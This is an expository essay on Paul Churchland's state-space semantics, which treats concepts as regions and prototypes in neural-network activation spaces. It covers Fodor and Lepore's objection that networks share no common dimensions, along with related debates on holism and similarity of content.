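# State-Space Semantics and the Comparison of Representations Across Neural Networks

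## Hidden units, activation spaces and mental content

State-space semantics is a theory of what gives a mental representation its meaning. The philosopher Paul Churchland developed it in the 1980s from work on artificial neural networks. In this theory, a concept is a region, or a position among other positions, in a space whose axes are the activity levels of the units inside a network, and concepts that lie close together in that space are alike in meaning. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that different brains and different networks have no such space in common, so nothing could make a position in one the same as a position in another. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied with a way to measure whether two networks represent things alike. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers now use related measures to compare representations across systems.

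### A network with three layers

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. The simplest arrangement has three layers. The input units receive a stimulus as a list of numbers, and the output units produce an answer. The hidden units lie between them, and their responses are learned in training rather than chosen by a designer.

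A hidden unit adds up the activations of the input units, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, plus a constant called the bias. It then puts the total through a squashing function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The usual choice in the 1980s was the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the total. For example, if three input units have activations 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 2, −1 and −0.5, and the bias is −0.5, then the total is 2 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the hidden unit's activation is about 0.73. The output units compute their activations from the hidden activations in the same way.

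Networks without a middle layer of hidden units fail at some very simple tasks. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explained that these networks fail because they map similar inputs to similar outputs, and the outside world determines which inputs are similar. The classic case is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs 00 and 11 have nothing in common, yet they need the same answer. Adding one hidden unit is enough to solve the problem. In a version they built by hand, the hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and it then keeps the output off. The output unit in effect receives a third input element, which makes the task solvable.

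Backpropagation is a procedure for finding such solutions automatically. Training starts from small random weights. An input passes forward through the layers, and the procedure compares the output with the desired one; the error is half the sum of the squared differences. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. It starts at the output units and moves back through the layers. To find the error signal for a hidden unit, it multiplies the signal from each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the squashing function. The procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the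 task specifies what the output units should do but not what the hidden units should do, so the procedure in effect determines what the hidden units represent. They did not think the procedure, as it stood, was a plausible model of how brains learn.

This became a central technique of connectionism, which models thought as activity in networks of this kind, whereas an older tradition had modelled it as the manipulation of symbols by rule. Much of the work was done at the University of California, San Diego. Rumelhart and Williams worked at its Institute for Cognitive Science (Hinton had moved to Carnegie Mellon), Churchland taught philosophy there, and Laakso and Cottrell wrote their reply there.

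The starting weights must be random because, if they were all equal, the hidden units would receive identical error signals, change in step and remain identical. But a random start also means that two runs on the same task can end in different places. When Rumelhart and colleagues let a network learn exclusive-or for itself, one run settled after 558 sweeps through the four patterns on roughly the mirror image of the hand-built solution. The hidden unit in this run came on when *neither* input was on. The task does not fix the number of hidden units either. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, solved exclusive-or with between 2 and 32 of them, and the larger networks learned faster, in about 120 presentations on average compared with 245.

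### From an input to a point in a space

Another network from the same 1985 report had eight input units, eight output units and only three hidden units in between. Its task was to turn on the output unit that matched the one active input unit, so everything it needed had to pass through three numbers. After training, the hidden units responded like this (the values must be rounded ones, since the logistic function never quite reaches 0 or 1):

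| Active input unit | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row is an activation vector, the list of activation values that one input produces across a layer of units. Its three numbers are the coordinates of a point inside a cube, which is the layer's activation space and has one axis per unit. A layer of a hundred units has a hundred-dimensional space, which can't be pictured, but the arithmetic is the same. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry*, also describe a brain region this way, as a space with one dimension per neuron in which each pattern of activity is a point.

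The Euclidean distance between two points is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The distance between the points for inputs 1 and 8 is √(0.5² + 0² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, and the distance between those for inputs 1 and 4 is 1.5. Every pair of raw inputs is √2 apart, so the hidden layer has placed some inputs closer together than others.

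In this case the neighbourhoods probably mean nothing. The task gives no reason to group input 1 with input 8, and Rumelhart and colleagues remark that the system often finds a code of zeros and ones, which puts the eight points at the eight corners of the cube and changes the distances as well as the coordinates. When a task has more structure, the hidden layer can reflect it. In the 1986 paper Rumelhart and colleagues trained a larger network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, of exactly the same shape. The network received a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and had to name the relative. Every person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that any two people were alike. Yet the first hidden layer represented each English person in a very similar way to the Italian in the same place in the other tree. One unit responded mainly to nationality,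 another to generation, and a third to the branch of the family. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right.

Networks with identical input-output behaviour can differ in every coordinate of their hidden-unit activations. Exchanging hidden units 1 and 3 of the eight-input network, along with all their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged, but input 1 now produces (0, 0, 0.5), which was the vector for input 8 in the original network. A hidden unit can also be reversed, so that it is off where it used to be on, if its weights change sign and the biases are adjusted to compensate. Three hidden units allow six orders and eight combinations of direction, so the network has 48 versions that no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish.

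Pearson correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of paired numbers follow a straight-line relation. The lists 1, 2, 4 and 10, 20, 40 have a correlation of 1, even though the numbers in the second are ten times larger. The correlation is −1 if one list falls along a straight line as the other rises, and a value near 0 means there is little or no straight-line relation.

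### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it is about or says, from its vehicle, which is the physical state that carries the content. The written and spoken forms of the word "rain" are different vehicles with the same content. In a trained network, the natural candidate for a vehicle is a pattern of activation across the hidden layer, or a cluster of such patterns. These patterns change with the input. In *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) contrasts them with the weights, which persist from one input to the next and hold the network's long-term knowledge.

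A symbol in a digital computer has an arbitrary relation to what it stands for, as Townsend also notes, so its physical form is no guide to its content. Activation patterns have distances between them, so the arrangement of these vehicles could be related to what they represent. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, thought that people excited about connectionism had largely missed this new focus on vehicles.

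Mental states with very different physical vehicles are supposed to be able to have the same content. A botanist and a child can both believe that the oak is taller than the fence, even though their brains don't match neuron by neuron and the botanist knows far more about oaks. Communication seems to rely on this, since a child who tells the botanist about the oak means to pass on her own belief. Psychology seems to rely on it too, since the generalization "people who want to stay dry and believe that it is raining tend to take an umbrella" can cover millions of people with differently wired brains only if they can share that belief.

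How much this matters depends on one's view of psychology. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan uses "hyper representationalism" for a strong position she finds in Fodor, on which cognitive science explains by appeal to states that have their content essentially, so that a state with different content would be a different state. Someone who holds that position needs a standard for when two thinkers' contents are the same. Egan's own account is more pragmatic and requires less of content. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, report Fodor and Lepore's argument that semantic holism, on which each thought's content depends on all the thinker's other thoughts, would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible.

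### Likeness of meaning as closeness

The idea that things alike in meaning lie close together in a space is older than connectionism. Psychologists in the 1960s used multidimensional scaling to turn people's ratings of how different things are into an arrangement of points whose distances fit the ratings. In 1969 Nancy Henley applied it to 30 common mammals. Her subjects rated how different the animals in every pair were, from 0 (identical) to 10, and a three-dimensional space, with size as one dimension, fitted the ratings reasonably well. In 1973 Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith used such distances to account for how quickly people confirm statements such as "a robin is a bird".

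The same year, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, gave Henley's space a harder test by using it to predict how people complete analogies. This was twelve years before Rumelhart's backpropagation report. They proposed that people complete "rat is to pig as goat is to ..." by taking the step from rat to pig, making the same step from goat, and choosing the animal nearest to where it ends. If rat, pig and goat have coordinates A, B and C, the ideal answer is at C + B − A. Of the four animals offered, the cow was nearest to that point. Thirty-five students ranked the alternatives for thirty such problems, and about 71 percent of their first choices were the nearest animal, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. This is good evidence for the space, because Henley had built it from other people's ratings in a different task.

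Distance is still an imperfect model of judged similarity. It is the same in both directions, but Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people more readily call North Korea similar to China than China similar to North Korea. Psychologists also had to infer the points in their spaces from behaviour, and no one could identify anything in the head that the axes corresponded to. In a neural network, each axis is a unit, and researchers can read the coordinates directly from the units' activations.

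Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman contributed a second idea in 1970. They proposed looking for a *second-order* isomorphism, a match between the relations among mental representations and the relations among the things represented. For example, the representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green. The representation of a square need not itself be square, so there is little point in looking for a first-order isomorphism, a match of structure between a thing and its representation. In their experiment, people judged how alike 15 American states were in shape, both from the names alone and from drawn outlines, and the two sets of judgments agreed closely.

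Shepard and Chipman compared representations with the world. Comparing one network with another raises a different problem. If one network sorts colours with three hidden units and another with five, there is no Euclidean distance between a vector from the first and a vector from the second, because their coordinates do not pair up. With equal numbers of units the distance could be calculated, but that alone would not make it meaningful. When two hidden units were exchanged, the same three numbers stood for input 1 in one network and input 8 in the other. Matching outputs do not show that the representations match either, since two networks can both get exclusive-or right with hidden units that respond to opposite conditions. Laakso and Cottrell asked how anyone could tell when two networks with different units and different weights represent their inputs in the same way. To measure this,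 we first have to say what the two networks would need to have in common.

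## Concepts as regions and prototypes in activation space

Paul Churchland's first answer was that the two networks would need to divide their activation spaces in the same way. He set this out in *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and, for a wider readership, in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). On this account, training partitions a hidden layer's activation space into regions, one for each category the network can distinguish. Each region has a prototype, its central or average point, though Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, also allow it to be a small volume. Recognising something as a face means producing an activation vector in the face region, and the closer that vector is to the prototype, the more typical the face.

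Churchland had already argued that everyday psychology, which explains what people do by their beliefs and desires, is a theory and probably a bad one. McCauley (1993) lists his complaints in *Brainwork*, a broadly sympathetic review of the 1989 book. The theory explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and it has few connections with the rest of science. It also models knowledge on sentences, which leaves out most skills and whatever infants and animals know. If sentences in the head do not carry content, something else must. From roughly 1986, according to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Churchland drew mainly on artificial neural networks. A trained network's weights and activation vectors look nothing like sentences.

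### Mines and rocks

The 1989 book uses the example of a network that distinguishes the sonar echo of an undersea mine from that of a rock. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski built the original in 1988, using a metal cylinder in place of a mine. The network's input for each echo was 60 numbers, one for the energy in each frequency band, and it had two output units, one for the cylinder and one for rocks. The task is hard because the echo from either kind of object changes with the angle at which the sonar strikes it. The network classified about 73 percent of new echoes correctly with no hidden units and about 90 percent with twelve.

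Training supplied the right answer for each echo but no description of what mine echoes have in common. The trained hidden layer still responded to mines with vectors in one region of its activation space and to rocks with vectors in another. Within each region, Churchland picked out a smaller area around the prototype. A clear mine echo produces a vector in the smaller area for mines, while a muffled one may produce a vector near the boundary between the regions, where neither output unit is strongly active.

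Closeness in the hidden layer has some causal effect on the network's output. Shea (2003) explains in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that the weights stay fixed after training, so two nearby points give the next layer similar inputs. They will usually lead to similar answers, unless a boundary runs between them. Shea also discusses NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into speech sounds. When they grouped its hidden-layer vectors by distance, the broadest division was between vowels and consonants, although the training targets were individual sounds.

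Churchland used the same idea for scientific explanation. He proposed that to understand a puzzling event is to activate the prototype of a kind of event one already knows well. Someone who hears scratching in the attic and suddenly takes it for mice activates a mouse prototype, and so also expects droppings, chewed cables and noise at night. If this is right, a physicist who comes to see light as a wave is doing the same kind of thing as the sonar network, but with a far richer prototype.

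### The face network

The main example in the 1995 book is a face-recognition network that Cottrell built with Michael Fleming. Its input was a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, so it had 4,096 input units, each set to the brightness of one pixel. Of its eight output units, one indicated whether the picture showed a face, one came on for men, one came on for women, and the other five gave an arbitrary binary number that served as the person's name. The hidden layer very probably had 80 units. Townsend gives that figure when he follows Fleming and Cottrell's account of the training, but he gives 256 when he summarizes Churchland's description.

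Fleming and Cottrell (1990) describe two stages of training in *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction*. The network first learned to compress 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures of other things by reproducing each picture at the output after passing it through the hidden layer. It received no names or sexes at this stage. They then passed the hidden activations to a second network with a single layer of connections and trained only that network to give the answers.

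The finished system classified every training picture correctly. Townsend reports that it also named the person in 98 percent of new photographs of the eleven people. With entirely new faces and scenes, it always told correctly whether the picture showed a face, and it identified the person's sex correctly about 80 percent of the time. It also stayed accurate over a considerable range of shifted or partly hidden pictures.

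Churchland described the hidden layer's activation space as a set of nested regions. One boundary separates faces from everything else. Another divides the face region into male and female regions, each containing smaller regions for individual people. The prototype for each sex is the average of its faces. A point midway between the two prototypes lies on the boundary and corresponds to a face of ambiguous sex.

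The perfect score on the training pictures is weak evidence for these regions. A single layer of connections can only draw flat boundaries, but in an 80-dimensional space a flat boundary can separate 77 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. The network could therefore have learned to sort the training pictures by an arbitrary label just as well. The new photographs are much stronger evidence, because the network had never received them and their points still fell on the correct side of the existing boundaries. The evidence is strongest for individuals and for faces in general. It is weaker for sex, because the male and female regions are based on only eleven people and the network got about one new face in five wrong.

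The two-stage training also complicates the claim that training partitions the space. The hidden layer was trained to reproduce pictures, without sex labels, and the later layer found boundaries that fitted the resulting arrangement. Townsend notes that Churchland did not explain this. The two-stage training arguably makes the example more interesting, because an arrangement learned without labels turned out to be useful for sorting faces by sex. But the male–female boundary belongs to the output connections, and different labels would have produced a different boundary across the same points.

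### Axes, regions and relative positions

Three claims about what gives a point its content are easy to confuse. On the microfeature reading, each axis stands for a feature, and a point's content is the list of its values on the axes. On the region reading, a point's content depends on which region it falls in. On the relative-position reading, a point's content depends on where it lies relative to all the other points, regardless of what the axes stand for.

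Suppose three networks with two hidden units each learn to sort apples, pears and hammers, and all of them do it perfectly. Their prototypes are these:

| Network | Apple | Pear | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.45) | (0.7, 0.2) |
| B | (0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| C | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.45) |

On the microfeature reading, the apple prototype has the same content in A and C, because each has one unit that responds to hammers and one that responds to pears, and an apple leaves both at 0.2. In B, both units respond most to hammers and also distinguish apples from pears, so neither matches a unit in A. On the region reading, the prototype has the same content in all three networks, because each has a region into which apples and only apples fall. On the relative-position reading, it has the same content in A and B. The points of B are those of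 A after a rotation and a shift, and in both networks the apple is 0.25 from the pear and 0.5 from the hammer. In C these distances are reversed, so apples there are more like hammers than like pears.

This disagreement also occurs in trained networks. Townsend trained two large sets of networks to recognise individual people from photographs, with hidden layers of between 5 and 25 units. The networks classified the faces accurately and grouped each person's pictures together in activation space. Yet the distances between the prototypes in one network were almost unrelated to those in another, with an average correlation of 0.07. The networks therefore have the same concepts of the people they recognise on the region reading, but hardly anything in common on the relative-position reading.

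Shea argues that the microfeature reading has held back attempts to find content in networks, often because people assume it without saying so. Designers choose what each output unit stands for, which tempts people to treat hidden units the same way. But hidden units often respond to strange mixtures of things, so their contents would be unlike any we ordinarily ascribe to people. On the microfeature reading, adding or removing one unit would also change the content of every vector in the layer. Cottrell's work on faces adds some direct evidence against this reading. He called the units of his compression networks "holons" because each responds to the whole face, not to a nose or an eyebrow. In *EMPATH*, a follow-up with Janet Metcalfe that used 40 hidden units and 160 pictures, the input pattern that an individual unit responded to looked like white noise. Face-like features appeared only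 when Cottrell and Metcalfe analysed the activity of all the units together.

Churchland's view changed over the years, but his early work already contained more than one reading. Townsend attributes the microfeature reading to his early examples and the relative-position reading to a 1998 article. The 1989 book contains a colour space in which each axis codes for a range of wavelengths, which fits the microfeature reading. The same book also contains the region reading. McCauley quotes a passage from it in which people react to the world alike "because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned", even though their connection weights differ. The book's discussion of colour also uses relative position, since colours that look alike have nearby points. In 1998, Churchland separated relative position from the axes and held that it fixes content. Shea dates the change to the same year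 and describes it as a substantially new idea, which followed a long exchange with Fodor and Lepore.

Even in 1989, Churchland thought that regions were only part of an account of concepts. Two networks with almost identical partitions can learn different things from the same new input because their weights differ. He wrote that partitions may be enough for accurate short-term prediction, but that explaining how concepts change requires the weights. Matching regions would therefore show that two thinkers sort things alike now, but not whether they would continue to do so.

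In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2005), Prinz describes the theory as holistic, prototype-based and neurally reductionist. How holistic it is depends on what content is taken to be. If content is relative position, moving the pear prototype in network A also changes the content of "apple", because it changes the distance between the two. If content is membership of a region, the pear prototype can move somewhat without changing the content of "apple".

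### Typicality, priming and complex thoughts

People agree that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. If the concept is a region with a centre, this difference can be represented by placing robins closer to the centre than penguins. A definition of "bird" does not predict the difference, because penguins satisfy it as fully as robins do. Churchland drew his notion of a prototype partly from the psychologists who had studied such effects.

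It is less clear that the prototype explains the network's behavior. The face network never calculates an average face or a given face's distance from it. Each output unit adds up weighted hidden activations, and its response grows as a point moves away from the boundary into that unit's region. A point beyond the male prototype, on the side away from the female region, would therefore activate the "male" unit more strongly than the prototype itself. Shea holds that networks can show typicality effects without having prototypes, and that prototypes don't determine content even where they exist. In the face network, at least, the prototype looks more like a researcher's summary of where the points lie than part of the mechanism.

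Similarity judgements are a more direct application, and they work best for colour. Churchland identified the experience of red with the pattern of neural activity at a certain location in a colour space. On this view, two colours look alike because their patterns are close. For faces the evidence is mixed. Townsend ranked people by how close their prototypes were in some of his larger networks, but thought it unclear whether anyone would agree with the ranking. Cottrell and Metcalfe had ten people and ten networks judge whether photographs were good examples of emotions such as "pleased" or "bored". The networks generally followed the human pattern, but they also accepted "angry" for some delighted faces, which hardly any person would do. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it forced the networks to give yes answers as often as the people did.

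Priming occurs when one stimulus speeds up the response to a related one. For example, people recognise "nurse" as a word more quickly just after reading "doctor". Distance in activation space could explain this, because a system should move from its present state to the next one sooner if the two are close together. But the mine–rock and face networks could not show priming, since they keep no trace of the previous input. The explanation requires a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back so that the state at one moment affects the next.

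Churchland also counted resistance to damage in the theory's favour. *Paul Churchland*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a network that still works with a tenth of its connections damaged. Small faults shift the activation vector a little, and a vector well inside its region will usually stay there. The same seems to hold for poor input, since the face network succeeded with partial pictures. But this would be true on almost any account that puts content in distributed patterns, so it doesn't favour prototypes in particular.

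The theory has the most trouble with thoughts that have a logical structure. The face network has a region for "not a face", but the average of thirteen pictures of various scenes is not a typical non-face, because there is no such thing. Combining concepts is also a problem. A goldfish is a very typical pet fish, but neither a very typical pet nor a very typical fish, so the prototype for "pet fish" does not lie anywhere obvious between the prototypes for "pet" and "fish". And if a network represented "the dog bit the man" by adding the points for dog, man and biting, it would have the same vector for "the man bit the dog".

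Later networks process sentences of this kind easily, so activation vectors can evidently carry the information. But Churchland's appeal to closeness to a prototype does not explain how the content of the whole thought depends on the contents and order of its parts. Shea accepts a similar limit for his own version, which treats clusters of activation points as the vehicles of content. He offers it for simple networks and some biological systems and says that it does not extend to conceptual thought. Churchland wanted a theory that also covered human concepts, including those of science.

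### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, set out at length in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), also treats objects as points and concepts as regions, with closer points representing more similar things. Its axes are qualities people can name, such as weight, temperature, pitch or the brightness of a colour. A theorist chooses them because they describe how people compare things, and can do so without knowing anything about neurons. The axes in Churchland's spaces are instead units in a network or neurons in a brain, and often nobody can say what any one of them stands for.

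Gärdenfors also proposed that the regions for natural concepts are convex, which means that if two points belong to a concept, so does every point on the straight line between them. For example, if two shades count as red, all the shades in between should too. Convexity fits well with prototypes because assigning every point in a Euclidean space to the nearest of several prototypes produces convex regions.

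State-space semantics does not require categories to be convex, and some are not. In exclusive-or, the point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between the inputs 01 and 10 and also halfway between 00 and 11, so the two categories cannot both be convex in the input space. A hidden layer can rearrange the points to make both categories convex, but whether it does depends on the network and the task. The flat boundaries in the face network happen to produce convex regions, but another hidden layer between those activations and the output would allow regions of almost any shape.

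The interpretable axes make it easier to compare two thinkers. If two people place colours by hue, brightness and saturation, we can ask whether their regions for red cover the same values on each axis. Two networks with different hidden units have no such shared axes.

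## Sameness of dimensions and the objection of Fodor and Lepore

Fodor and Lepore thought the lack of shared axes was fatal to Paul Churchland's theory. They made the case in the last chapter of *Holism* (1992) and again in a 1996 collection of essays about him and Patricia Churchland. After several rounds of replies, they summarised their objections in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). Fodor had a rival theory, on which a concept gets its content from a causal connection with the things it is about, regardless of its relations to other concepts.

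### The argument from dimensions

The argument runs as follows:

1. Two people's concepts are alike in content if they occupy similar positions in the same space.
2. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
3. Two dimensions are the same only if they mean the same, that is, only if they stand for the same property.
4. So the theory can explain why two concepts are alike in content only by assuming that other things, the dimensions, are already the same in content.

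Suppose one network has three hidden units, another has five, and both recognise dogs. The first responds to a typical dog with (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and the second with (0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9). To calculate a distance between these vectors, we could pair each unit of the small network with a unit of the large one and ignore the two left over. There are 60 ways to do this, and the distance between the two dog vectors ranges from 0.14 to 1.14 depending on which we choose. The largest possible distance in the unit cube is 1.73.

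The natural way to match units across networks is by what they respond to. If the first unit of the small network and the last unit of the large one both track how furry a thing is, we pair them. But then we are relying on the fact that two units share the content "furry" to decide whether two dog vectors are alike in content, and sameness of content is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Churchland's illustrations encouraged the idea that axes have meanings. In the 1995 book he drew a space of faces whose axes stood for features such as the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore pointed out that if one axis stood for the weight of the face's owner instead, closeness in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike. They also compared the theory with the traditional view that a concept is a bundle of features, such as "furry" and "barks". A bundle of features is a point in a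 space where every axis has only two values, so they expected the old problems of choosing and identifying features to return as problems about axes.

### Semantic holism

Fodor and Lepore's wider target was semantic holism, which makes every content depend on all the others. People often arrive at it from the more modest idea that a concept's content depends on the inferences it takes part in. Someone who couldn't infer that a dog is an animal would seem to lack the concept of a dog, while someone who didn't know that dogs descend from wolves would seem to lack only a fact. Separating these cases in a principled way requires a distinction between analytic truths, which hold by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had drawn this distinction satisfactorily. If nobody can, there is no obvious reason to count only some inferences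 as part of the concept.

Molecularism, an intermediate view, holds that only some inferences fix a concept's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* reports the familiar criticism that molecularism is unstable because it seems to need the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. It adds that philosophers have become more hopeful that a version of molecularism can work. On the relative-position reading, Churchland's theory leads to holism without any premise about inference.

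Strict holism about meaning is awkward because no two people have exactly the same beliefs, and no one keeps the same beliefs for long. Block's *Holism, mental and semantic* gives the example of changing one's mind. Suppose a child accepts the sentence "whales are fish" and later rejects it. The sentence now plays a different part in her reasoning, so under strict holism its meaning has changed, and what she now rejects is not what she used to accept. It is then hard to say in what sense she changed her mind. A similar problem arises when two people seem to disagree, since each may be talking about something slightly different.

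Fodor and Lepore thought such consequences were reason enough to reject holism, but some of their critics found this premature. *Holism without meaning* (1993), a review of the book, accepts that holism about meaning makes communication unintelligible but denies that it rules out psychological laws. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, agrees that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but argues that it can avoid them in practice.

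Holists can also reply that content might depend on all of a person's beliefs and still survive most changes in them, just as the average mark of a class depends on every pupil's mark even though many different sets of marks have the same average. This seems right, but the holist still has to explain which changes content survives. For state-space semantics, that means explaining which movements of a point change its content.

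### Similar contents in place of identical ones

Holists usually answer that similar contents are enough. *Holism* acknowledges that philosophers widely assume this. Pollock (2020), in *Holism, conceptual role, and conceptual similarity*, describes the same position as the view that people often have similar thoughts but never thoughts of exactly the same type. Churchland's theory was attractive partly because it seemed to turn this vague idea of similarity into a calculable distance.

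*De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, a Portuguese article on the dispute, compares the proposal to rebuilding arithmetic without the equals sign. A mathematician who distrusted equality might replace 2 + 2 = 4 with statements like 2.001 + 2 ≈ 4. One might object that approximate equality doesn't carry over from step to step. If 4 ≈ 4.001 and 4.001 ≈ 4.002, a thousand such steps lead from 4 to 5.

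Fodor and Lepore gave several reasons why similarity could not do the work of identity:

- **Truth.** "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a person in that state is not dead. If "is dead" picked out a range of similar conditions, the sentence could come out true too early.
- **Explanation.** If someone wants a diamond and believes she can get one only by going to a certain shop, she will tend to go there. If she believes the shop sells zircons, the contents of her desire and her belief are still similar, but she has no reason to go.
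- **Combination.** A sentence about a leopard on a mat partly resembles the word "cat" in meaning, because both involve felines. It also partly resembles a sentence about a destructive explosion, because leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" has nothing much in common with the sentence about the explosion.

All of these rest on the point that things are always similar in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. As Fodor and Lepore remark, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look very much like a landscape without one.

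Some of these examples are weaker against Churchland than against a looser notion of similarity. The tiger example concerns similar landscapes, but a theory of content needs similar representations. A well-trained hidden layer can place two nearly identical pictures far apart if they call for different responses. The leopard example switches the basis of comparison halfway through, from being feline to being dangerous. A single fixed measure of distance prevents such an abrupt change, because if A is within 0.1 of B and B is within 0.1 of C, then A is within 0.2 of C. Similarity would degrade gradually over a few steps, though many small steps could still add up to a large difference.

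The diamond example is harder to answer. Explanations by belief and desire often depend on small differences, and no single threshold of closeness seems right for all of them. Still, much of psychology consists of rough generalisations with exceptions, and these might still hold if we could measure how close one person's concepts are to another's. Fodor and Lepore's other claim, that nobody has such a measure for people whose spaces have different dimensions, is therefore more important.

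### What the axes stand for

One could argue that two people's state spaces have the same dimensions by claiming that every dimension stands for a sensory property, such as brightness, pitch or warmth. A causal theory could then explain what each dimension means without appealing to other concepts. For example, a dimension would stand for brightness because brightness reliably changes the activity along it. According to *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, Fodor and Lepore allowed in their 1996 essay that two creatures would share a space on this account if their sense organs were identical in every detail. They suspected that Churchland believed something like this without admitting it.

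Fodor and Lepore found this unacceptable because it made the theory a form of concept empiricism. *Empiricism and vehicles of thought* (2020) distinguishes several strengths of empiricism. The strongest, which Locke and Hume favoured, is that all thoughts consist entirely of perceptual representations or copies of them. It is easy to see how this might work for LEMON, but much less clear which colours, sounds and textures would make up JUSTICE, PRIME NUMBER or GREAT-AUNT.

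Jesse Prinz is one of the few recent philosophers to defend the strong version. In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, he notes that Churchland and his critics agreed on little except that Hume's empiricism should not be revived. Prinz argues that empiricism is more workable than both sides assumed, so state-space semantics might withstand the objections by accepting it. But he thinks empiricism raises further difficulties for the theory, so he does not conclude that Churchland has won the debate.

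Even if Prinz is right about empiricism, people may not share the sensory dimensions the argument requires, because their senses differ. A person with red–green colour blindness lacks one of the distinctions that most people's colour vision provides, so that person would have different sensory dimensions from most people and, by premise 2, a different space. They could not then share LEMON, or any other concept that has colour among its dimensions. *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica* reports that in 1998 Churchland conceded that his earlier account might have implied a Humean empiricism, and that this would be ruinous because people differ in what their neurons respond to and in how many they have, even near the sense organs.

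The alternative is to let axes stand for any property, but then the theory needs a criterion for which properties are axes and which are regions. A red apple has a high value for redness, so we might place APPLE in a space of colours, but we could equally place RED in a space of fruits, close to the apple end. Fodor and Lepore asked what makes one of these right and the other wrong. Adding more axes doesn't help, because the theory uses the axes to explain the concepts inside the space but doesn't explain the axes themselves. In the extreme case every concept has its own axis, and we learn only that dogs have a high value on the DOG axis.

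State-space semantics also risks a regress. On Fodor and Lepore's reading, placing DOG high on an axis for barking makes the inference from "dog" to "barks" part of the concept DOG. The axis for barking therefore can't get its meaning from its relation to DOG, because that explanation would be circular. It could get its meaning from a position in another space, but the axes of that space would need meanings too.

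In *State-space semantics and meaning holism* (1993), and again in 1996, Churchland replied that hidden units need no individual meaning. This fits findings from trained networks such as Cottrell's face networks, whose individual units looked like noise. It also counts directly against premise 3. If an axis is only the activity of a unit, we can identify it without knowing what it means, and we don't have to explain where its meaning comes from.

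Fodor and Lepore replied in the 1996 essay that the axes might stand only for neural or psychophysical quantities, but that the result would then not be a semantics, because a semantics sorts mental states by their content, not their causes. They developed the point further in 1999. As it stands, their argument doesn't show that positions in such a space lack content. The letters D, O and G mean nothing individually, but the word they spell has a meaning. Patterns over meaningless units might have meanings too.

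Churchland's reply avoids the circle, but it provides no way to compare the network with three hidden units and the network with five. If the axes are simply units, the two networks have different axes, and premises 1 and 2 don't settle whether their dog vectors are alike. Someone who accepts the reply has to give up the idea that likeness of content requires positions in the same space.

Churchland also appealed to causal relations with the world. Fodor and Lepore understood him to mean that these relations fix the meanings of the axes, and they asked why causal relations shouldn't fix all other meanings too. If red things give the redness axis its content, then dogs could give the concept DOG its content, and position in a space would be unnecessary. That is more or less Fodor's own theory. But a causal link between dogs and DOG wouldn't explain why people find dogs more like wolves than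 like hammers, or why they are more likely to confuse dogs with wolves. Positions might still be needed to explain this, even if they don't determine which animals the concept is about.

### Different beliefs about dogs

Fodor and Lepore also objected that state-space semantics has no way to separate what a concept requires from collateral information, the philosophers' term for whatever else a thinker happens to believe about the thing. This objection would apply even if two people had exactly the same axes.

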